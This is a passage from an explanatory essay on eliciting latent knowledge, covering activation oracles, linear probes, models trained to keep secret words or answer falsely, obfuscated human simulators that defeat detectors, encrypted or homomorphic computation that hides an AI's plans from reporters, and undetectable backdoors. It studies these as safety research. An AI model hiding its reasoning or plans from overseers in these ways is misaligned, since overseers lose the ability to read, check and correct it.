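2. They write a prompt for the decoder, which they call an oracle. It contains the layer's number, one placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
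3. The oracle processes this prompt. After its second layer, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. They compare the oracle's answer with the correct one and adjust the oracle's weights to make the correct answer more likely.

In the third step, they scale the recorded activation v to the same length as the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

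Suppose the oracle's own activation h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the recorded activation v is (0, 20). Scaling v to length 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to h gives (3, 9). Without the scaling, v would be four times as long as h.

The training set had about a million examples. Some reused Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations. This task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

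These oracles need about the same resources to run as their targets. Each one starts from the same weights as its target and does about the same amount of computation per token. Training adds only a small set of adjustments, which one can merge into the existing weights, so the oracle need not be larger than the target. If weights shared with the target don't count, the oracle's size is only that of the adjustments. Finding an oracle through training also took little computation. It took 10 hours of processor time on one type of Nvidia chip for a target with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on another type for one with 70 billion.

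### Secrets that do not appear in the prompt

Li and colleagues showed that a decoder as large as its target could do well on common benchmarks just by reconstructing the input text. A better test uses questions about things that the target learned in training and the prompt doesn't mention.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The researchers could recover the word both by questioning the model and by analyzing its activations.

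Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 models of this kind, each with a different secret word. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. They gave it activations from prompts that tried to make the model reveal its word, then asked it one direct question. It named the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Guessing from the whole language would almost never produce the right word, so this is good evidence that the oracle read something from the activations.

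Another of their tests is less convincing. The target, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, receives an instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and follows it without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but the encoded instruction is in the prompt, and base64 can be decoded without a key. A reporter with 70 billion parameters might reconstruct the encoded text from the activations and decode it itself, as the strong chess program analyzed the weak program's position itself.

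Li and colleagues used a harder test, in which the decoder had to produce names it had never seen. The target learned about invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The two decoding methods, Patchscopes and LIT, scored 0% on all six kinds of question. When the researchers instead shuffled real attributes among the people, LIT still scored no more than 8% on any kind of question.

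Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of this second test, because the original data were not public. They taught target models facts about 100 invented people, such as that a person's favorite food was pizza. They then gave the oracle the models' activations from a prompt that contained only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked it about that person's attributes. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, accuracy reached 35%, but more varied training made no measurable difference.

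The only information in the prompt was a name, so reconstructing the prompt would not have been enough to answer the question. Some of the improvement could still come from better guessing, because a trained oracle is more likely to answer a question about sport with a popular sport. One could test this by giving the oracle the activations for a different person's name and checking whether its accuracy falls back to 5%.

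The open models themselves answered over 80% of direct questions about these people correctly, so the oracle recovered only a small part of the facts they had learned. But a model that has read only Maria Silva's name may not have retrieved her favorite food yet. The fact would then be in the model's weights but not in the execution trace, so no reporter could read it from the trace. The models also did barely better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues reworded the questions as yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the models had not learned the facts in a very general form. A low score for the oracle therefore doesn't establish that it failed to read something that was in the trace.

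Li and colleagues suggest a different way to tell the two sources of knowledge apart. Researchers could collect questions that the target and the decoder answer differently from the same text. If the decoder switched to the target's answer once it received the target's activations, it would probably be reading them.

### Does a larger reporter read more?

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train oracles that depend less on reconstructing the text. They split the target's written reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions, along with several smaller changes, raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

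The activations seemed to help on some tasks, such as explaining why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. On that task, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with a single activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat that of an ordinary copy of the target that read the full text, but only the oracle had received special training.

Bauer and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison early in the project. They trained a copy of the target the same way as the oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence, but it is what one would expect if the copy can recompute the activations from the text. They note that an oracle would still be useful for locating information within a model or for examining a different model.

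On the tasks in two studies, decoders with billions of parameters read no more from activations than linear probes with a tiny fraction as many. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles specifically for narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never did significantly better. Li and colleagues compared LIT with a linear probe on the invented people, after teaching the decoder the same invented world as the target. LIT's accuracy averaged 24% over the six kinds of question, and the probe's averaged 25%. They thought the probe's answers were more likely to come from the activations, because the probe had no knowledge of its own to draw on.

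This doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the oracles and probes also differ in their training and in how they answer. To test the penalties that Christiano and colleagues proposed, one would train reporters of several sizes on the same labels, with and without a penalty on run time, and count how often each gives the true answer where the labels are missing or wrong. None of the comparisons above does this, but the quirky models would suit it well, since researchers know both the true answer and the false one.

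A larger reporter also makes errors that a probe can't make, some of which depend on how one asks. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on one family of models tended to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. On a test for flattery, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", it ranked a flattering case above a non-flattering one 83% of the time. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an untrained decoder that received the activations for a scientific document. When asked for the topic, the decoder answered that the document was empty, but when asked to continue an abstract, it produced text that contained information about the topic. The paper also reports that LatentQA's results could not be reproduced from the released code and model.

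Oracles often make up answers too. Bauer and colleagues reduced this by asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer. It also takes about ten times as much computation, so an oracle that matches the model's computation on one answer would exceed it here.

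*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no labeled questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. This encourages descriptions that include whatever the activation contains, but it may not favor conclusions over raw input. A description that quoted the original text could let the second model recompute much of the activation, so researchers would still need to check the descriptions for reconstructed input text.

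### The model's own speech

The simplest reporter is the model itself. Asking it a question takes no extra weights or training and only a little more computation, and other reporters don't always do better. On the secret-keeping tests, the best method without access to activations was to have the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues' oracle, which is trained to read the model's activations, matched or exceeded this method on two of the three kinds of secret but did worse on the third.

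But the vault's owner can't trust what the model says. The quirky models output falsehoods for Bob, even though a small probe could read the truth. *Split Personality Training* (2026) takes an approach between asking the model and using an external decoder. It trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, which gives the persona direct access to the model's internal states. But a persona trained on answers that people can check could still become a human simulator.

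Even an honest model may be unable to report everything it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studies which representations a model can put into words. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how changes in an activation affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the lens as a way to find the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize".

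Suppose that a small change in one direction makes the model more likely to mention a diamond, by 2, 4 and 3 percentage points in three contexts. The average is 3 points, so the lens associates this direction with the word. If a change in another direction has effects of 5, −5 and 0 points, the average is zero, and the lens finds no association. (These numbers are invented.)

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the verbalizable representations form a privileged set that the model can use for reports, deliberate reasoning and other flexible purposes. Most of the model's processing takes place outside this set. They compare the set to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, where a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report while the rest stays unconscious. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that Gurnee and colleagues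 found the set in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is not fully independent, because they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* argues that the result doesn't show whether the model has subjective experiences, but a definition of knowledge doesn't need to settle that.

If most of a model's processing can't be put into words, a definition that counted only what the model can say would leave out much of what it computes. The set of things the model can say is closer to Demski's Level 1, which requires the awareness that he thought deception depends on. The Jacobian lens might therefore help to separate two cases that a linear probe would treat alike. If the vault's predictor represents the theft in a form it could put into words but says that the diamond is safe, its answer looks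 more like a lie. If it represents the theft only in a form it can't put into words, its answer may be false without being deceptive, and making the predictor more honest would not help the owner.

The lens could also miss facts that a model can report. If a direction makes the model say "diamond" in some contexts and avoid the word in others, its effects cancel out in the average, and a model that has learned to conceal a fact might well have such a direction for it. So even if the lens found no verbalizable representation of the theft, the model might still be able to report it.

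## Can a model use information that no affordable reporter can find?

A reporter may be small and fast to run but still out of reach because finding or training it takes too much compute. Information is computationally hidden if the model's state determines it but no procedure within the available compute can find or read it. The vault's owner would like to know whether such information can guide what the vault does or only sit in the system unused.

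### Three ways to treat an encrypted message

Suppose the vault's sensors again pick up a message between two thieves, encrypted with a 256-bit key. The AI that runs the vault might store the message and never decrypt it. It would then act the same way whatever the thieves were planning, so under a definition based on use, it doesn't know the plan.

If we define knowledge by extraction, whether the AI knows the thieves' plan depends on the key. If the thieves choose a new key every night and the AI never receives it, a reporter would have to break the cipher. But if they always use the same key, it can be built into the reporter. This adds only 256 bits to the reporter's length, and decryption is fast, so the reporter easily meets a limit on size and run time. L-knowledge has the same weakness, because it requires only that a short, fast program exists. Someone without the key could find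 this program only by trying up to 2^256 keys. To conclude that the AI doesn't know the plan, we also have to limit the computation used to find the reporter.

The AI might instead have the key and decrypt the message while it runs. A reporter can then read the plan in the execution trace, which includes even values that the AI overwrites a moment later. The AI therefore knows the plan under the extraction definition, but it knows the plan under a definition based on use only if it uses the plan, for example to forecast two people at the back door.

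Or the AI might act on the plan without any step that shows it plainly. This is possible because a program can calculate with disguised numbers. Suppose one thief reports how many people are at each door, and disguises each number by adding a secret mask and keeping the last three digits. Three people at the front with a mask of 412 become 415, and five at the back with a mask of 731 become 736. A program that adds the disguised numbers gets 1,151, or 151 after dropping the first digit. Someone who knows the masks adds them too, which gives 143, and subtracts:

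151 − 143 = 8.

The program that did the addition never held the numbers 3, 5 or 8. Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any calculation, though it takes much more computation. An AI could use it to choose a response to the thieves' plan, then send the encrypted choice to a machine elsewhere. That machine would hold the key and lock one door or the other. The vault would respond to the plan, so the system knows the plan if we judge knowledge by use. But if we judge it by extraction, the AI doesn't know the plan, because nobody without the key could read it from the AI's trace.

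### Does a plan give away the facts behind it?

Demski's conjecture, if true, would rule this out. It holds that any fact a system's plans rely on is L-known for some fairly low L. Roughly, a system relies on a fact if it would act differently were the fact different, and presumably still achieve similar ends. Christiano seemed to assume something similar in his reply. He thought extracting only what a model uses to lower its loss was strictly less demanding than extracting everything L-known, which is true only if every fact the model uses is also L-known.

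The best argument for the conjecture is that the trace already contains the AI's work, so a reporter doesn't have to repeat it. The argument for Christiano's hoped-for bound on the reporter's computation is similar. Suppose the AI uses a great deal of computation to infer from faint vibrations in the floor whether a guard is asleep, and unlocks a side door only when the guard is. In the simplest case, the reporter can infer from the unlocked door that the guard is asleep. If the action also depends on other facts, the reporter can copy the later part of the AI's computation, run it once with the guard asleep and once with the guard awake, and see which run produces the action the AI took. This takes at most about twice as much computation as the AI used.

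To run the computation both ways, though, the reporter needs a value that it can switch from "asleep" to "awake". If the AI has such a value, the reporter could just read it. The argument is therefore convincing for facts that the AI represents with a separate value, but nobody doubted that a reporter could read those.

The remaining cases can be tested with values disguised by masks. If the AI removes the disguise itself, the masks are in its trace and a reporter can recover each number with one subtraction, so the conjecture holds. If another machine removes the disguise, with new masks every night, no program can recover the plan from the AI's trace, so the conjecture fails. One could reply that the other machine is part of the system, because nothing can carry out a disguised instruction until the disguise is removed. But even then, only the instruction "lock the back door" has to appear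 plainly, and the facts that led to it can stay disguised.

The wording of the conjecture also allows a counterexample that involves no disguised calculation. Suppose the AI sends an accomplice a message encrypted with the accomplice's public key, which is the product of two secret primes. If the primes had been different, their product would have been different, and the AI would have sent a different string of digits for the same purpose. So the plan seems to rely on the primes, although the AI doesn't know them and no known program could find them in a reasonable time. One could reply that the plan relies on the product and not on its factors. That seems right, but it requires specifying the form in which a plan uses a fact, which Demski's definition doesn't do.

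### Ten activations out of ten thousand

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a suitable reporter exists. Suppose a layer has 10,000 activations, each either 0 or 1, and the predictor stores whether the guard is asleep as the parity of ten of them, with an odd number of 1s meaning asleep. A reporter with a list of those ten positions needs ten look-ups. Each position takes 14 bits to write down (2^14 is 16,384), so the list takes 140 bits. The fact is therefore L-known at a very low level.

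To find the list, a researcher has to choose among

10,000! / (10! × 9,990!) ≈ 3 × 10^33

possible sets of ten. It isn't possible to approach the right set gradually. A set with nine correct activations and one wrong one matches the labels half of the time, no better than a random set. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain, accuracy gives no feedback about a guess unless the guess is exactly right. A linear probe would score 50%, and the researcher might conclude that the layer contains nothing about the guard.

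If the predictor used only two activations, there would be about 5 × 10^7 possible pairs. Testing each pair on 1,000 labeled nights would take 5 × 10^10 checks, which is roughly the number of operations a language model with 10 billion parameters performs to process two or three tokens.

With ten activations, the difficulty is the search rather than a shortage of data. Singling out one set takes 111 bits, and a label that is wrong 20% of the time still supplies up to 0.28 bits, so about 400 labels could be enough in principle. If every label is correct, the search is manageable. Each night gives one linear equation, and with a little over 10,000 nights the researcher can solve the equations by ordinary elimination in about 10^12 steps. Wrong labels ruin this method because it combines many equations, and the errors accumulate.

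How hard the search becomes depends on how many labels are wrong. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) gives a method that takes about (ηn/k)^k steps, where η is the share of wrong labels, n the number of activations and k the number in the parity. When labels are barely better than coin tosses, a method described in *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) takes about n^(0.8k). The following figures leave out constant factors, which could add several zeros:

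| Activations in the parity | Share of labels that are wrong | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10^10 |
| 10 | 3% | 6 × 10^14 |
| 30 | 3% | 10^30 |
| 10 | Nearly 50% | 10^32 |

So an owner with good labels could probably find a fact hidden in ten activations, but not one hidden in thirty. 10^32 steps would be enough to run the 10-billion-parameter model on 5 × 10^21 tokens, far more text than people have ever written. Nobody has proved that the search must be this hard. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) says it is an open problem whether some method avoids this rapid growth in steps as k increases, even for parities whose size grows very slowly.

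Making the reporter larger doesn't help. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, from a single artificial neuron to transformers, on parities of k inputs out of n, with k between two and four and n at most 30. The networks succeeded, but the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. A lower bound of this kind applies to gradient descent on any architecture when a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

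The search is much easier if the predictor uses the fact. A later layer will then usually compute the parity, and a linear probe can read it there. The researcher can also flip the activations one at a time and rerun the rest of the predictor. Flipping any of the ten reverses the parity, which reverses whatever the predictor does about the guard. This takes 10,000 runs instead of 3 × 10^33 guesses. In a real network, many other activations would also affect the forecast, so the researcher would need to recognize the change that comes from the guard. Still, the example gives some reason to expect that a fact the predictor uses will be easier to find than one it only stores.

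### Does the predictor know where to look?

Demski hoped that Level 1, at which the predictor has to know what it knows, would limit the computation needed for the search. In the parity example, a Level 1 predictor would represent the ten activations and the fact that they hold the answer. A reporter could then read their positions instead of guessing them. Demski thought this might solve the computational problem entirely, though perhaps with a weaker guarantee of safety.

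But the list is 140 bits, and the predictor could store them in a form just as hard to find. The reporter would then need to know where the list is, and so on. The regress ends only if the predictor keeps some list in an easily found form, perhaps because it can put the contents into words. Level 1 doesn't guarantee that the predictor keeps such a list.

Level 1 also leaves out some facts that a model uses. Christiano pointed out that a model's behavior might depend on its estimate of a fact without the model having introspective knowledge of that dependence. For example, an AI might unlock the door whenever the guard sleeps without representing why it does so. A reporter limited to Level 1 could then fail to mention the guard while the diamond disappeared.

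### Human simulators in disguise

Reporters can also contain information that is hard to extract. Several proposals for the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prizes were designed to detect a human simulator from its activations. A simulator has to include a model of human reasoning, so its activations should help to predict other things about people, such as how they would answer when they are unsure. Developers could train a second network to make these predictions from the reporter's activations and penalize the reporter if the predictions were accurate. Or they could measure how much they had to change the reporter to make it predict human behavior well, since a small change would suggest that it was a simulator.

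The Alignment Research Center answered with an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but carries out the simulation in scrambled form. As an extreme case, it appealed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs that many cryptographers believe is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can determine which of them a rewritten version came from. The second network would then learn no more from the scrambled simulator's internals than from its answers. Obfuscation also defeats proposals to penalize a reporter that someone could easily adapt to work with many predictors.

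Scrambling adds computation, so the counterexample requires that simulating a human be much simpler and faster than translating. If the simulator takes 10^6 steps and the translator 10^12, the scrambled simulator is still faster as long as scrambling multiplies its run time by less than a million. The Alignment Research Center said that simpler forms of scrambling would be enough to defeat each of the actual proposals. It didn't claim that ordinary training tends to produce scrambled simulators, but a penalty on reporters that are easy to analyze would push training toward them.

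### Prime numbers and their imitators

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano considers a predictor that might have nothing to report. His example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a and divide a^n by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all divide 560.

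Suppose someone uses the test to search for a prime with some additional property. If few primes have the property and many composites do, the search may return a Carmichael number. For example, a search for a number above 3 that passes the test and is divisible by 3 could return 561, but never a prime. Similarly, the vault's search for plans might return one in which the diamond looks safe because someone has tampered with the camera. If the predictor handles tampering as the Fermat test handles 561, it forecasts the right footage without distinguishing a safe diamond from a fake one. Christiano says that in some sense such a predictor doesn't know whether the sensors are accurate, and couldn't answer that question honestly.

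A definition by use gives conflicting answers depending on which cases are compared. The test fails 559, which is 13 × 43, and passes 561, so it responds to the coincidence among the factors of 561. But it also passes the prime 563, so it doesn't respond to whether a passing number is prime. Similarly, the predictor would forecast different footage if nobody had tampered with the camera during the robbery, but it forecasts the same footage for successful tampering as for a safe diamond.

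A definition by extraction can count information that the test never uses. The usual fast way to compute 2^561 is repeated squaring, which passes through 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280. Divided by 561, these leave remainders of 263, 166, 67 and 1. Each remainder comes from squaring the one before, so 67 squared leaves 1. When n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. A reporter could read this from the trace with a few comparisons, although the test never uses it. These comparisons are the basis of a better test, Rabin–Miller, which people did not discover until the 1970s. The reporter takes very little computation to run, but finding it required a discovery in number theory.

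Christiano worries about this search because someone who has learned the Fermat test has no obvious automatic way to extend it to the better test, which is more complex and might be harder to learn. He knew of no example in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient procedure can distinguish them. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If no efficient procedure can distinguish the mechanisms, penalizing the reporter is useless because there is no honest reporter for training to find, and analyzing the predictor's internals fails for the same reason.

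### Explaining a network while it trains

In later work, the Alignment Research Center looks for explanations of a network's behavior that an algorithm can use, even if no person can understand them. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that short explanations exist for a certain kind of outrageous coincidence. The coincidence involves circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits, and it occurs when no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and under a random scrambling each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output. The expected number of matches is therefore about 1,024. The chance of none is about e^(−1024), or one in 10^445, so a circuit with no matches presumably has some structure that prevents them.

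The conjecture is that some efficient checking program accepts every circuit with no matches when given the right short explanation, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given. Like L-knowledge, the conjecture concerns existence and gives no method for finding the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already called finding explanations that are specific enough a natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

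The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) also limits the computation spent searching for an explanation. In one version of its central conjecture, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm runs alongside training and builds up an explanation as the network acquires structure. If the two take equally long, explaining the network doubles the total computation. This is close to requiring that a decoder use no more computation than the model, but the limit applies to finding the decoder rather than running it.

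Watching the training matters because obfuscation could make the finished network impossible to analyze. In a more recent overview, the Alignment Research Center says that if someone could obfuscate the weights adversarially, standard analysis of them would be hopeless in the worst case. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a related result about hidden triggers. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can reliably detect them in the worst case, although information about how the model was trained might help. The parity experiments offer some encouragement, because the networks' weights moved steadily toward the right inputs while their error rate showed no improvement. Someone who watched the weights could have seen this progress.

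These ideas are far from a usable reporter. By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center believed it had a suitable method for networks with random weights, and it had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. According to the later overview, the center doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem about identifying structure. Work on detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, which is closest to the vault problem, is mostly paused, and nobody has stated the hope behind it as a precise conjecture.

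### Should hidden information excuse a system?

A standard that forbids a system from knowingly causing a catastrophe needs a rule for systems that act on information nobody can extract. One option is to excuse such a system because no practical method could have extracted the truth from it. Christiano could imagine doing this if knowledge were clearly defined, much as he would not call it an alignment failure if an AI started a nuclear war in the way a similarly competent human would. But he thinks people should be very hesitant to do so while "knowledge" is so vague, because they could use the vagueness to explain away any failure they don't understand. He is concerned about an AI that makes creative and competent plans that disempower humanity, whether or not it knows it is doing so.

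Excusing such systems would also reward companies for making their systems harder to read, because a system would count as knowing only what an affordable reporter can find. For example, the vault that locks its doors in response to an encrypted plan would meet the standard because the plan is encrypted.

The other option is to say that a system knows whatever information it uses. The encrypted vault would then know the thieves' plan, and the AI that unlocks the door when the guard is asleep would know that the guard is asleep. Investigators could sometimes show that the AI uses this fact without reading the trace, by running it in simulations with the guard asleep and awake and comparing what it does. But they can vary only the facts they think of and know how to simulate. They would not think to vary a physical property of transistors that no human understands, so a system could violate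 the standard without anyone being able to show it. For a predictor like the Fermat test, they would also have to decide which comparison counts.

Counting use seems the better choice for deciding what a system must not do, because it doesn't make the owner's ignorance a defense. But then a clean report from every affordable reporter can't establish that the system complied. As a possible precaution, Christiano suggests monitoring how hard it is for an AI to answer questions honestly about what is happening in the world. If that became harder as the vault's predictor grew, the owner could stop relying on the predictor before its plans depended on facts that nobody could extract.
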